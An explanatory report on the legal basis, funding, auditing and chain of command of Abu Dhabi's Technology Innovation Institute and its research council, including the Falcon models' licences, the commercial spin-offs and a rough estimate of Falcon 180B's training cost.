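# How Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is funded and governed

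## The law that created the research council and pays for the institute, 2019 to 2020

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research laboratory in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates. Its best-known product is Falcon, a family of AI models first released in 2023. Amazon (2025), whose cloud service offers several Falcon models, describes TII as the creator of the series. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds) and run them independently of TII. An open-weight release need not include the training data or code, and someone who downloads the model may not know what went into it or who decided to release it.

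TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), a public body that Abu Dhabi set up in May 2020. ATRC's *Our Structure* lists TII as its applied research arm, with ten research centres, alongside ASPIRE, which manages research programmes and competitions, and VentureOne, which commercialises the results. ATRC says it has almost 1,000 staff. Since January 2024 a second body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), has set the emirate's AI policy. Accountability means having to explain decisions to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. Abu Dhabi's own laws largely determine who that is for TII.

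### Who makes law in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi's hereditary Ruler, who is also President of the UAE, issues the emirate's laws. Each law opens with a list of older statutes that the Ruler has reviewed and a statement that the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, has approved the text. The statement does not mention a vote by an elected assembly. The Executive Council and its chairman also issue their own resolutions, for instance to appoint boards. In 2020 the Ruler was Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and his half-brother Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince, chaired the Executive Council. Mohamed has since become Ruler, and his son Khaled is now Crown Prince and chairman of the Council.

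The federal government has its own budget and auditors, separate from Abu Dhabi's. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decretal Law No 26 of 2019 on Public Financial Management* (2019) governs federal money, and a 2011 federal statute covers the State Audit Bureau. Abu Dhabi has its own 2017 finance law and its own state audit office, the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority. ATRC and TII fall under the emirate's system. Federal law still applies to them in some matters, such as crime and company law, but the law that created ATRC gives no role to the federal finance ministry or the federal auditors.

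### The authority that came before

Abu Dhabi first created a smaller body, the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority, under Law 29 of 2019, which Khalifa issued on 30 October 2019. According to the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2019), the authority belonged to the emirate's Department of Education and Knowledge and reported to it every six months. The department could also run the authority's personnel, accounts and purchasing. The programmes the authority was to manage itself were for academic research. An advisory board of trustees was optional.

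This arrangement lasted less than seven months. Law 14 of 2020, dated 20 May, repealed the earlier law and replaced the authority with ATRC. According to ASPIRE's summary, the new law gave ATRC oversight of all research and development in the emirate. Much of the wording, which appears in the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2020) for 31 May, comes directly from the 2019 law, but ATRC reports to the cabinet, whereas the authority reported to a department. A governing board replaces the optional trustees. ATRC may also found companies, which was not among the authority's listed powers. The new law is stricter in one respect, because it drops the exemption from the emirate's financial rules that applied to the authority's contracts for scientific research.

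### What ATRC may do, and who can change it

Article 2 of Law 14 makes ATRC a separate legal person affiliated with the Executive Council. The Council may move ATRC to any other body without a new law from the Ruler.

Article 4 lists eleven functions. In the text that the Abu Dhabi Government printed, ATRC needs the Executive Council's approval for the general policy on advanced technology research and the standards used to approve and fund research contracts. It can carry out most of the other nine itself. It sets priorities within the government's general direction, runs research programmes, supervises government-funded research, decides on grants to universities and individuals, founds companies and laboratories, and manages the commercial use of the resulting intellectual property. The definition of "advanced technology" barely limits these functions, since it covers AI, robotics, food,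 construction, petrochemicals and academic work with no commercial aim.

The Executive Council, Abu Dhabi's cabinet, has full control of ATRC's mandate. It may add functions, delete them or transfer them elsewhere, and it must agree before ATRC hands any of its powers to another government body or a private firm. The list of functions in the 2020 law may be out of date, because a later resolution could have changed it without amending the law.

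Articles 5 to 7 set up two levels of management, a board and a secretary-general. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints both. The board has at least five members, who serve renewable three-year terms. It approves ATRC's plans, organisation, fees and draft budget and submits them for higher approval. The secretary-general runs ATRC from day to day, opens its bank accounts, hires experts and sets their pay, and represents it in court. He also sits on the board, so he takes part in approving his own proposals.

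Mohamed bin Zayed filled these posts on the day the law came out. The two resolutions, in the same issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette, made his son Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairman of the board and Faisal Al Bannai secretary-general. The other members were Sara Awad Issa Musallam, Mohammed Ali Al Shorafa Al Hammadi and Shaikha Salem Al Dhaheri, which brought the board to the legal minimum of five. Khaled was already a member of the Executive Council, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of the first board meeting, *Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council*. He therefore sat both on the board that submits ATRC's plans and in the cabinet that rules on them. In August 2023 Khaled, by then chairman of the Executive Council, named a new ATRC board with himself as chairman, in a resolution published in the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2023).

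Al Bannai was also managing director and chief executive of EDGE, the state arms group, according to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). An arms maker is an obvious customer for some of the research that ATRC went on to fund, such as directed energy and autonomous robotics, and the government may well have wanted that link. But Law 14 has no rule on outside posts, and it does not require board members or the secretary-general to recuse themselves from decisions that affect another employer.

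Article 8 requires ATRC to report every three months to the Executive Council, or to whomever the Council delegates, on its work, achievements, budget and finances. ATRC must report twice as often as its predecessor did.

### How TII came into being

Law 14 and the two resolutions do not mention TII, and no separate law, decree or resolution creating it has been found. The probable legal basis is the clause in Article 4 that lets ATRC establish companies, "including the establishment of laboratories and incubators". TII's legal form is consistent with this. Technology Innovation Institute's *Privacy Policy*, in effect since April 2021, gives its full name as "Technology Innovation Institute - Sole Proprietorship L.L.C", a limited liability company with a single owner. A brochure for one of its centres, Technology Innovation Institute's *Innovation for the planet's energy transition* (2024),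 also carries the letters LLC. The policy does not name the owner, but ATRC is by far the most likely one, since it presents TII as its own arm. Such a company would normally be created by registration, which may be why the gazette contains no founding act.

IPQwery's page *Technology Innovation Institute* lists the institute's first trade marks under 2019, before ATRC existed. IPQwery aggregates trade-mark and patent records, and dates on such sites can be misleading, so this is at most a hint that the name, or a plan for the institute, is older than the council that owns it.

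The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) launched publicly on 10 November 2020, the date on its announcement, *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global center for advanced technology research* (2020). The government's version, the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global centre*, says staff had begun arriving within two months of a first board meeting in August. TII opened with seven research centres, for quantum research, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. TII, which later made the Falcon models, started out closer to a security and defence laboratory, and its centre for AI and digital science appears only in later lists. The media office credited the launch to Khaled's directions and promised TII "committed long-term funding" and the freedom to decide quickly, but did not name a sum.

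### One budget, from draft to approval

Article 10 of Law 14 allows ATRC five kinds of income: yearly government appropriations, returns on its own investments, grants and donations approved by the Executive Council, outside support for specific research, and any other revenue the Executive Council approves. Appropriations follow a fixed procedure. In the text of the law published by the Abu Dhabi Government, the secretary-general drafts the annual budget and submits it to the board, which approves it and sends it to the Executive Council for approval. The first financial year ran from 20 May 2020 to 31 December 2021.

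ATRC's draft then goes through the emirate's general budget process. The lawyer Rai (2017) explained in *Overview of Law No.1 of 2017 on the Financial System* that the public budget covers the government and its agencies but not state-owned companies. ATRC fits the category of government agencies. Under a January 2022 amendment, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2022), the Department of Finance reviews and combines the drafts of all government entities and submits the result by the end of November to the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which approves the public budget by resolution. If the Supreme Council has not approved it by the new year, the department can keep entities running within the previous year's limits.

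The Ruler chairs the Supreme Council under a law of December 2020, published in another issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2020). Khaled bin Mohamed was among the council's first members, so he belonged to all three bodies through which ATRC's budget passes: ATRC's board, the Executive Council and the Supreme Council. Three approvals are a weaker check when the same person takes part in each, though he was one of several members and chaired only ATRC's board.

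Some contracts need separate approval even after the budget is approved. A resolution of the Executive Council, published in the official gazette in August 2023, set a general ceiling of 150 million dirhams (about $41 million) on what the head of a government entity may approve. Operating contracts above that sum go to the Executive Council and its committees. The resolution exempts three entities, but not ATRC, so a very large purchase of computing power by ATRC itself would need the Council's consent.

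TII's spending plans may fall outside the public budget, because its legal form suggests that it is a state-owned company. The board of such a company approves the annual budget and sends the Department of Finance a copy, under the 2022 amendment in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette. State-owned companies must follow central rules to borrow, lend or raise capital, but their spending plans are not part of the public budget. If TII is one of these companies, the Executive Council approves the money that ATRC receives but not necessarily a line-by-line plan for TII. None of these laws sets out how ATRC divides its appropriation among its arms or on what terms TII gets its share, and the budget procedure does not show what TII spent on training Falcon.

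### Money outside the budget

The fourth kind of income, covered by Article 10(4), is financial support from "the public and private sectors, individuals and various scientific research funding institutions" for specific research. ATRC spends this money on the purposes attached to it and, according to the text published by the Abu Dhabi Government, "outside the approved budget of the Council". Article 10(4) does not require the Executive Council's approval, unlike the clauses on donations and other revenue.

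This clause departs from the usual rule. Under the 2017 finance law, as Rai summarised it, government agencies may not receive grants, subsidies or donations unless these are within their approved budgets. However, the Abu Dhabi Government had already gazetted an almost identical clause in the law for the 2019 authority. The clause also has an innocent explanation, since research bodies commonly keep a sponsor's earmarked money apart from their general funds.

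"Public sector" includes other arms of the state, so a ministry, a state company or a security agency could pay for a particular project at ATRC without the money passing through the budget that the Executive Council approves. It is not known whether any of them has done so, or whether any such money reached Falcon. Money from outside the budget would still be subject to some supervision, because the quarterly reports must cover all of ATRC's financial affairs and the auditors' remit has no exception for earmarked funds.

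### The auditors and what they may disclose

ATRC has two kinds of auditors, one of which is external. Article 12 of Law 14 requires one or more external certified auditors, and ATRC's board chooses them and sets their fees. Under the 2019 law, the parent department did this for the old authority, so ATRC has more say over who audits it than the authority did.

The Accountability Authority sits above these private auditors and now works under Law 16 of 2023, published in the October issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2023). Its remit under Article 28 covers every council and agency of the emirate, every company that the government or its entities wholly own, directly or through others, and every company in which they hold more than 25 per cent. The threshold was 50 per cent until an earlier audit law in 2020, according to Gulf Today's *Khalifa issues law to regulate Accountability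 Authority* (2020). ATRC falls under the article as a council, and TII does as a company if ATRC owns it. The Ruler can also extend the audit to any body that receives government money.

The Authority's staff audit accounts and review the working papers of private auditors. They check whether spending matches the approved budget items, whether purchasing followed the rules, and whether internal controls and computer systems work. They can enter offices unannounced, copy any record and inspect government bank accounts. A wasteful computing contract at TII would fall within their remit. Law 16, as the Abu Dhabi Government published it, covers money, management and compliance with rules, but not the quality of what a laboratory makes. An auditor would therefore have grounds to ask about the safety of a Falcon model only if some other rule had already set a standard for it.

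The Authority sends its report to the body it has examined, which has 30 days to respond. If that body ignores the recommendations, the Authority's chairman may report it to the Ruler. If it disputes them, Article 34 leaves the decision to the Ruler, who also appoints the chairman, approves the Authority's budget and receives its annual report. This meets the definition of accountability in one direction, because someone can check ATRC's explanations and act on them. But ATRC's law also comes from the Ruler, and he chairs the council that approves its money, so nobody independent would judge a failing that began with his own instructions.

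Article 12 requires the Authority's staff to keep everything they see in their work confidential, during and after their service, unless the chairman consents in writing or a court orders disclosure. A breach can bring one to five years in prison, a fine of 200,000 to two million dirhams (roughly $54,000 to $545,000), or both. Employees of the audited bodies have some protection under Article 25 of the law in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette, which says that a person who reports financial or administrative wrongdoing to the Authority does not violate a confidentiality agreement. The article does not extend this protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. Under Article 14, the Authority also investigates leaks of official data and statements that damage the emirate's financial reputation.

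Law 16 requires the Authority to publish its regulation on integrity and transparency and its disclosure rules in the gazette, but no article requires it to publish an audit report, its annual report or the accounts of any body it audits. Law 14 does not require ATRC to publish its budget, quarterly reports or audited accounts either. The statute that the Abu Dhabi Government gazetted in December 2020 makes the Supreme Council's papers secret, with the same prison terms and fines for disclosure. That secrecy appears to cover the draft public budget once the Department of Finance has submitted it.

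Law 14 allows ATRC to publish its accounts but does not require it to. ATRC's public page about itself lists its chairman, headcount and achievements, starting with Falcon, but includes no budget, accounts or audit report. If ATRC or TII has released any of these documents elsewhere, it did so voluntarily.

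## Falcon's licences, its cost and the arm that sells the research, from 2021

The 2020 law allows ATRC to found companies and manage the commercial use of its research, and ATRC seems to have used both powers when it created VentureOne to sell what TII invents. ATRC launched VentureOne on 5 January 2022, according to TII's *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm* (2022) and Forrester (2022), who reported it for the defence publisher Janes. ATRC wanted VentureOne to "monetize all IP being generated at TII's centers and beyond". VentureOne did not yet have much to sell. TII had filed five patents in the previous twelve months, though it also counted more than 200 publications.

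### Who owns VentureOne

VentureOne builds companies around TII's research and seeks outside investors for them. ATRC's *About VentureOne* describes this work but gives no legal form, shareholders or accounts. The best evidence of ownership is the official announcement of AI71, the company that sells services built on Falcon. The announcement, reprinted in Al Jundi's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed launches Advanced Technology Research Council's new AI*, describes VentureOne as a subsidiary of ATRC. ATRC therefore very probably controls it, though there could be a minority shareholder. It is unclear whether VentureOne publishes accounts, and the state auditors do not have to publish what they find there.

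Ahmed (2026) interviewed VentureOne's chief executive, Reda Nidhakou, for *Inside VentureOne*. Nidhakou said that ASPIRE finds a customer with a problem, TII develops the technology and VentureOne takes it to market. New ventures get early government-backed money through ATRC, so they need not give up shares to outside investors at the start. Nidhakou did not say how much they get. VentureOne had looked at more than 100 opportunities and was pursuing about five, in addition to its four existing companies.

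Nidhakou also told Ahmed that a venture inside a government programme already has official endorsement when it enters procurement talks. That helps a young company but makes its sales harder to interpret. If ATRC funds a venture and another Abu Dhabi agency buys from it, both the funding and the revenue are public money, so the sale is weak evidence that anyone else wants the product.

### The royalty that lasted a week

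Falcon was TII's best-known product, and TII at first planned to charge for it. The first licence (TII, 2023), dated May 2023, covered six models of up to 40 billion parameters. Use was free if it earned no revenue. Anyone who expected revenue had to email TII for permission, and TII would set a royalty in its reply. The default rate was 10 per cent of revenue from the model above $1 million a year, so a company that made $3 million from Falcon in a year would have owed $200,000.

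The licence also covered other models trained on text that Falcon had produced. TII treated these as derivative works, and selling them required the same permission. Non-commercial users who passed on a modified Falcon had to supply its source, which the licence defined to include training datasets. TII exempted its own release from that duty and supplied only the trained models. The licence had no rules against harmful uses.

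TII (2023) added a licence file to its online repository for Falcon 7B on 25 May. Six days later it removed the royalties on Falcon 40B and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and resale (TII, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, 2023). TII said it was responding to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". It probably also wanted users, since companies had good reason to avoid paying royalties on a model from a little-known laboratory.

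Under the first licence, a royalty was due only on the anniversary of TII's permission, so TII almost certainly collected nothing from Falcon 40B. TII then moved the model to Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what people use it for. TII can release later models under different terms, but it cannot withdraw the rights of people who already have a copy of Falcon 40B.

### Hosting limits and a use policy

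TII took back some of that control with Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released in September 2023 under a new licence (TII, 2024). Most uses were free, including commercial ones, but a company had to apply to TII for a separate licence for "hosting use", which meant offering the model to third parties as a shared or managed service that they could query or fine-tune over the internet. The published terms give no price for this licence. A company could still build Falcon 180B into its own product, as long as the model ran in the background.

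The restricted use was probably the most valuable one. At two bytes per parameter, Falcon 180B takes up about 360 gigabytes, far more than a single chip of the time could hold, so many customers would have preferred to rent access from a cloud company. TII could decide which cloud companies could sell this access. TII also required redistributors to pass on the hosting limits "as set out in Section 8", but this was a drafting error, since Section 8 deals with trademarks and the limits are in Section 9.

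The same licence introduced an acceptable-use policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibits four things:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors "and/or living beings in any way"
- generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- defaming, disparaging or harassing others

Read literally, the policy's ban on harming living beings would rule out weapons and also pest control, and its ban on disparaging others could cover a harsh review or criticism of an official. Spreading false information is a breach only if the user means to harm someone, so doing it carelessly is not a breach. The policy binds only those who use Falcon under the licence. TII owns the models and needs no licence, so the policy does not limit what TII does with them.

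In 2024 TII dropped the hosting limits for new models. Its licences for Falcon 2 11B in May and Falcon Mamba 7B in August let anyone offer the models as a service without asking TII. In December TII stopped writing a licence for each model and introduced a general one, the TII Falcon License, which applies to any model that carries its notice. It is royalty-free and requires anyone who makes a public statement about a model derived from Falcon to credit TII. The four prohibitions in TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) match those of 2023. The old licence for Falcon 180B, with its hosting limits, stayed on TII's website beside terms from November 2025.

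Falcon-H1, a family of models from 2025, still used the general licence, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. TII's model card *Falcon-H1-7B-Base*, the page of basic facts that accompanies the download, also lists a Falcon licence. But Middle East AI News reported that Falcon Arabic, which TII announced alongside Falcon-H1, was not then available for download.

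### Who can change or enforce the terms

TII can change the rules for models that people have already downloaded. The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, but users must comply with the latest version of the acceptable-use policy. TII tells them to check its website for updates but does not promise to notify them, and no clause limits what it may add. A company that built a product on Falcon 3 could find that a use TII allowed in 2024 is a breach in 2027. It is unclear whether a court would uphold a drastic change, because a new prohibition could make an irrevocable licence worthless.

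TII may also name a successor in writing to take over its role under the licence. The terms do not require users' consent, so ATRC could in principle have TII hand the role to VentureOne or AI71. The terms do not specify who inside TII decides on a change to the policy, or whether ATRC must approve it. ATRC probably has some say, since the 2020 law makes it responsible for the commercial use of its intellectual property.

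TII has less power to enforce the licence than to change it. It cannot see how people use a model on their own computers, or switch the model off. The licence has no procedure for complaints or inspections and names no court or governing law. Its only express termination clause concerns people who sue over patents. TII could still argue that a prohibited use falls outside the permission it gave and infringes its copyright, but it would first have to learn of the breach and find a court willing to hear the case. Redistributors must include the restrictions in their own contracts as enforceable terms, which leaves some of the enforcement to companies with little reason to do it.

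Other developers were not much clearer. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a 2023 survey of ten leading developers found that all disclosed which uses they allowed, but only three disclosed how they enforced their rules.

TII has far more control over its own app. Under the terms that took effect in November 2025, TII may suspend a user without notice, and it owns the rights to whatever the app generates. Users may use the answers they receive but may not use the app to train a competing service. UAE law governs the agreement, and disputes go to UAE courts.

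In its newest release, in October 2026, TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, along with a speech-recognition model and one that reads Arabic text in images. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presented the dialect model on Hugging Face on 6 October. The next day's announcement, in Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), offers Falcon-Emirati through Falcon Chat, TII's chat service, and names no licence for any of the three models. If Falcon Chat is the only way to use Falcon-Emirati, TII can change the terms or withdraw access at any time. If TII has also released the weights, its ability to do so depends on their licence.

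Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary-general, told Al Bayan's readers that having such capabilities at home gives the UAE the freedom to set its own priorities. In the 2023 press release launching AI71, he had made a "firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing" the Falcon models, but the licences do not oblige TII to release anything in future.

### AI71

ATRC launched the company AI71 in November 2023, two months after Falcon 180B came out. Khaled bin Mohamed, who by then chaired both ATRC's board and the Executive Council, presented it. TII would keep making the models, and VentureOne would take AI71 to market, beginning with medicine, education and law. Customers could run the models on their own machines and keep their data private. ATRC expected this to appeal to large companies and foreign governments.

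Falcon alone gave AI71 little advantage, since competitors could download most of the models for free. The hosting limits on Falcon 180B may have been an exception, because TII could have licensed AI71 and refused a rival, though there is no evidence that it did. The launch text that Al Jundi reprinted emphasised data more. AI71 would offer access to "vast storehouses of anonymized data" in its three fields, and Al Bannai referred to the UAE's centralised datasets. Medical and school records are sensitive even without names, and the text gave no details of who had approved this use or on what conditions. It presented the government's quick decision-making as an advantage that would let the company bypass lengthy processes.

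AI71 started with seven partners, including Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which brings together more than 30 government entities through digital services. Amazon's cloud arm was to supply computing power, and a company named CNTXT was to label data.

AI71's business had changed by 2026. Ahmed described it as a maker of productivity software for companies, and Nidhakou said its staff had grown from 40 to more than 200. He mentioned agreements with several clients but gave no revenue figures. In June 2026 AI71 and the asset manager BlueFive Capital led a $60 million funding round for CNTXT AI, according to Wamda's *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A to deploy secure AI infrastructure* (2026). AI71 had earlier bought LocAI, a previous company of CNTXT AI's founder, Mohammad Abu Sheikh.

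The $60 million is the total for the round, and Wamda does not give AI71's share or the price of LocAI. It is also unclear where AI71 got the money, which may have come from its sales or from ATRC. If it came from ATRC, government research funding passed through at least one company, and perhaps two, before it reached a private start-up. The Executive Council approves ATRC's budget, but the 2020 law does not require it to approve each investment by a company further down the chain.

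Nidhakou runs VentureOne and sits on the board of AI71, a company that VentureOne created and promotes. Parent companies often put their executives on the boards of their subsidiaries, and the arrangement lets VentureOne supervise AI71, but it does not provide an independent check.

### SteerAI, QuantumGate and Nabat

VentureOne's other companies sell technology from outside the Falcon programme. Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi to launch tech ventures on data security, smart mobility* reported a plan for three ventures in data security, autonomous mobility and agricultural technology. QuantumGate and SteerAI fit the first two descriptions, and Nabat is probably the third.

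QuantumGate sells protection against future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. VentureOne launched the company at CyberQ, a security event in Abu Dhabi, according to ITWeb Africa's *ATRC's VentureOne Launches QuantumGate to Secure Data for the Quantum Era*. Nidhakou told Ahmed that critical infrastructure projects across the country were installing QuantumGate's products. SteerAI makes CoreX, a system that lets existing vehicles drive themselves off-road, so a customer can automate a fleet gradually without replacing it. SteerAI had signed a few local partnerships.

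Nabat works on restoring ecosystems and has a multi-year contract with the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi for the emirate's mangrove programme. Nidhakou became Nabat's chief executive in 2025. Public money is clearly on both sides of the contract, because ATRC's commercial arm created Nabat and the Environment Agency, a government body, is its main named customer. The contract may well be good value, but outsiders would need its price and terms to judge.

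### Pledges, spending and the cost of Falcon 180B

The largest sums made public are commitments. ITWeb Africa reported that ATRC announced a $200 million fund at the World Governments Summit in February 2024 to help developing countries gain access to technology. The same year, ATRC and TII announced the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support open-source AI, to which ATRC reportedly committed $300 million. These announcements are not evidence that ATRC paid the money out, and the $300 million should not be read as the cost of developing Falcon.

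In a call for proposals published by TII, AI71 also promised computing power to developers with the best ideas for using a model called Falcon 10B. The call gave no monetary value for the prize.

There is no known public bill for training a Falcon model, but a rough estimate is possible for the largest. When Falcon 180B came out, Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, put its training at about 7 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised chips that train AI models, in this case Nvidia's A100. The figure is plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and TII trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens:

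6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion relevant operations a second. At half that speed, the work would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours.

In 2023 an A100 cost very roughly $1.50 an hour under a long reservation and $4 an hour on demand from a large cloud company. Those prices give a range for the final training run:

- low: 7 million × $1.50 = $10.5 million
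- high: 7 million × $4 = $28 million

The estimate leaves out salaries, data collection and cleaning, failed runs, smaller trial models and the cost of running Falcon 180B after its release. Together these could easily exceed the cost of the final run. A discount would lower the cost, and a customer that rents thousands of chips at once can usually negotiate one.

Even the high figure, about 103 million dirhams, is well under the 150 million limit on what the head of a government entity may approve. ATRC would therefore not need the cabinet's separate consent to buy a training run of this size on its own.

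## The AI council of January 2024 and the chain of command since

For its first three and a half years, ATRC was the main body planning Abu Dhabi's technology research. On 22 January 2024 Mohamed bin Zayed, as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating another such body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, AIATC would develop and implement policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. The announcement did not mention ATRC or TII. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* gives a longer list of tasks, including drawing up financing plans, choosing investment priorities and developing digital infrastructure.

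No published text of AIATC's law has been found, although ATRC's law appeared in the official gazette eleven days after the Ruler signed it. The June 2024 gazette from the Abu Dhabi Government (2024) lists a single law, Law 6 of 2024 on the courts, so AIATC's law is probably one of Laws 1 to 5 of that year. Outsiders know about AIATC's powers from official announcements, which leave unclear whether AIATC can give ATRC orders, who approves AIATC's plans, and whether the new law amended Law 14 of 2020, which governs ATRC.

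### Who sits on AIATC

The Ruler appoints AIATC's members, while the chairman of the Executive Council appoints ATRC's board. AIATC began with six members, with Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Ruler's brother, as chairman and Khaled bin Mohamed as vice-chairman.

The Ruler has enlarged the council (AIATC) twice, and no members left either time. Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) dates the first addition, of three members, to 12 February 2025. The Ruler added two more that October, as Sharjah 24's *UAE President reconstitutes AI & Advanced Technology Council* (2025) reported on the 23rd. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* lists the October members and names Khaldoon Al Mubarak as secretary-general.

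Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* and *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* mention many of the members' other posts. The table gives posts they held in 2025 or 2026 and shows who was on the ATRC board that Khaled named in August 2023.

| AIATC member | Joined | On ATRC's 2023 board | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahnoon bin Zayed (chairman) | January 2024 | No | Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi |
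| Khaled bin Mohamed (vice-chairman) | January 2024 | Yes, as chairman | Crown Prince; chairman of the Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | January 2024 | Yes | Chief executive of Mubadala; vice-chair of MGX |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | January 2024 | No | Chair of the Department of Finance; MGX board |
| Faisal Al Bannai | January 2024 | Yes | Secretary-general of ATRC; chair of EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | January 2024 | No | Chief executive of G42; MGX board |
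| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | No | Head of the President's office for strategic affairs |
| Sultan Al Jaber | February 2025 | Yes | UAE industry and advanced technology minister |
| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Yes | UAE investment minister |
| Humaid Abushibs | October 2025 | No | President of the UAE Accountability Authority |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | October 2025 | Yes | Chair of the Department of Government Enablement |

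Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42 is the emirate's best-known AI company. MGX is an investment company that AIATC announced in 2024.

The two councils' memberships have increasingly overlapped. Of the seven people on ATRC's 2023 board, three joined AIATC at its creation, five belonged to it by February 2025, and all but Mansour Al Mansouri did by October 2025. Those six are a majority of AIATC's eleven members, so ATRC's board could in principle outvote everyone else on the council that is supposed to set its direction.

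That count depends on a board whose term has expired. Khaled's resolution, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette, gave the members three-year terms from 7 August 2023. No renewal or replacement has been found, although the members may have stayed on. The previous board was appointed for three years in May 2020, and its term also seems to have ended more than two months before Khaled named a new one.

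Several other council members matter to TII. Al Zaabi's department reviews ATRC's draft budget. Al Kuttab's department was one of AI71's launch partners, so he represents a likely customer for products built on Falcon. Peng Xiao is chief executive of G42, which competes with TII to some extent because a G42 company helped to build Jais, an Arabic language model released in 2023. It is reasonable to want G42's expertise on a policy council, but Xiao helps to set research priorities for a field in which his company competes with a public laboratory.

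Abushibs is the most surprising choice. His title appears to refer to the federal audit office, which has no role under ATRC's law, rather than Abu Dhabi's own Accountability Authority. Even so, an auditor who helps make a policy is badly placed to judge later whether the money for it was well spent.

### Where the two councils' tasks overlap

The table compares the eleven functions in the law that the Abu Dhabi Government published in 2020 with the tasks announced for AIATC. The comparison is rough because the functions come from a statute and the tasks come from press releases.

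| ATRC's legal function | Nearest announced task of AIATC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Propose general policy and strategic plans | Develop and implement policies and strategies | Clear |
| Set research priorities | Set priorities for investment and research | Clear |
| Write standards for approving and funding research contracts | Set mechanisms for research and development | Partial |
| Plan research and financing programmes | Draw up financing, investment and research plans | Clear |
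| Run research programmes | Carry out research initiatives | Clear |
| Launch, approve and supervise government-funded research | Start research initiatives | Partial |
| Approve grants to universities and individuals | None announced | None |
| Found companies and laboratories, and accept investment | Carry out investment initiatives | Partial |
| Build partnerships with funding institutions | Work with local and international partners | Partial |
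| Sign agreements with research institutions | Work with local and international partners | Partial |
| Manage the commercial use of its own research | None announced | None |

AIATC's tasks also include developing digital infrastructure, which ATRC's law does not list. ATRC's remit extends well beyond AI, while the announcements do not define the "advanced technology" in AIATC's name.

Most of the clear overlap is in policy, priorities and plans. AIATC most likely sets Abu Dhabi's goals for AI, while ATRC runs the laboratories. But AIATC may also carry out research initiatives, and nothing published makes clear what happens if one of them duplicates a TII programme.

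### Whether TII is "under" AIATC

The evidence that AIATC has the legal power to direct TII is weak. The Executive Council controls ATRC and could attach it to AIATC or redirect ATRC's quarterly reports there, but no announcement indicates that it has done either. The January 2024 law could also grant AIATC that power. The best evidence is the state news agency's account of an October 2026 AIATC meeting, printed by Al Bayan, which calls AIATC Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research. However, that phrase comes from the report's closing description and does not establish who may overrule whom.

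Tahnoon issued the resolution naming a new board of trustees for Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, under the President's directives, according to Aletihad. The newspaper identifies him as both Deputy Ruler and chairman of AIATC, so it is not certain which office gave him the power. Khaled named the most recent ATRC board, but he did so five months before AIATC existed. The next appointment will be better evidence of who oversees ATRC. If Khaled signs it as chairman of the Executive Council, the 2020 arrangement is probably intact, and if Tahnoon signs it, ATRC has probably moved to AIATC.

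AIATC's influence on ATRC through shared members is much easier to establish. Khaled is Tahnoon's deputy on AIATC, but he chairs the Executive Council, which ATRC answers to, and he chaired ATRC's last known board. He can therefore turn an AIATC priority into an instruction to ATRC without any new legal power. He could also refuse, in which case the Ruler, who is Khaled's father and Tahnoon's brother, would presumably decide. Al Bannai presents ATRC's position to AIATC and relays the council's priorities to the laboratories.

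*Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (Middle East AI News, 2024) argued that the new body moved technology policy closer to the Ruler and the Executive Council. It is doubtful that policy moved closer to the Executive Council, because ATRC already belonged to it and the same man chaired both. The main change was that the new body brought in Tahnoon.

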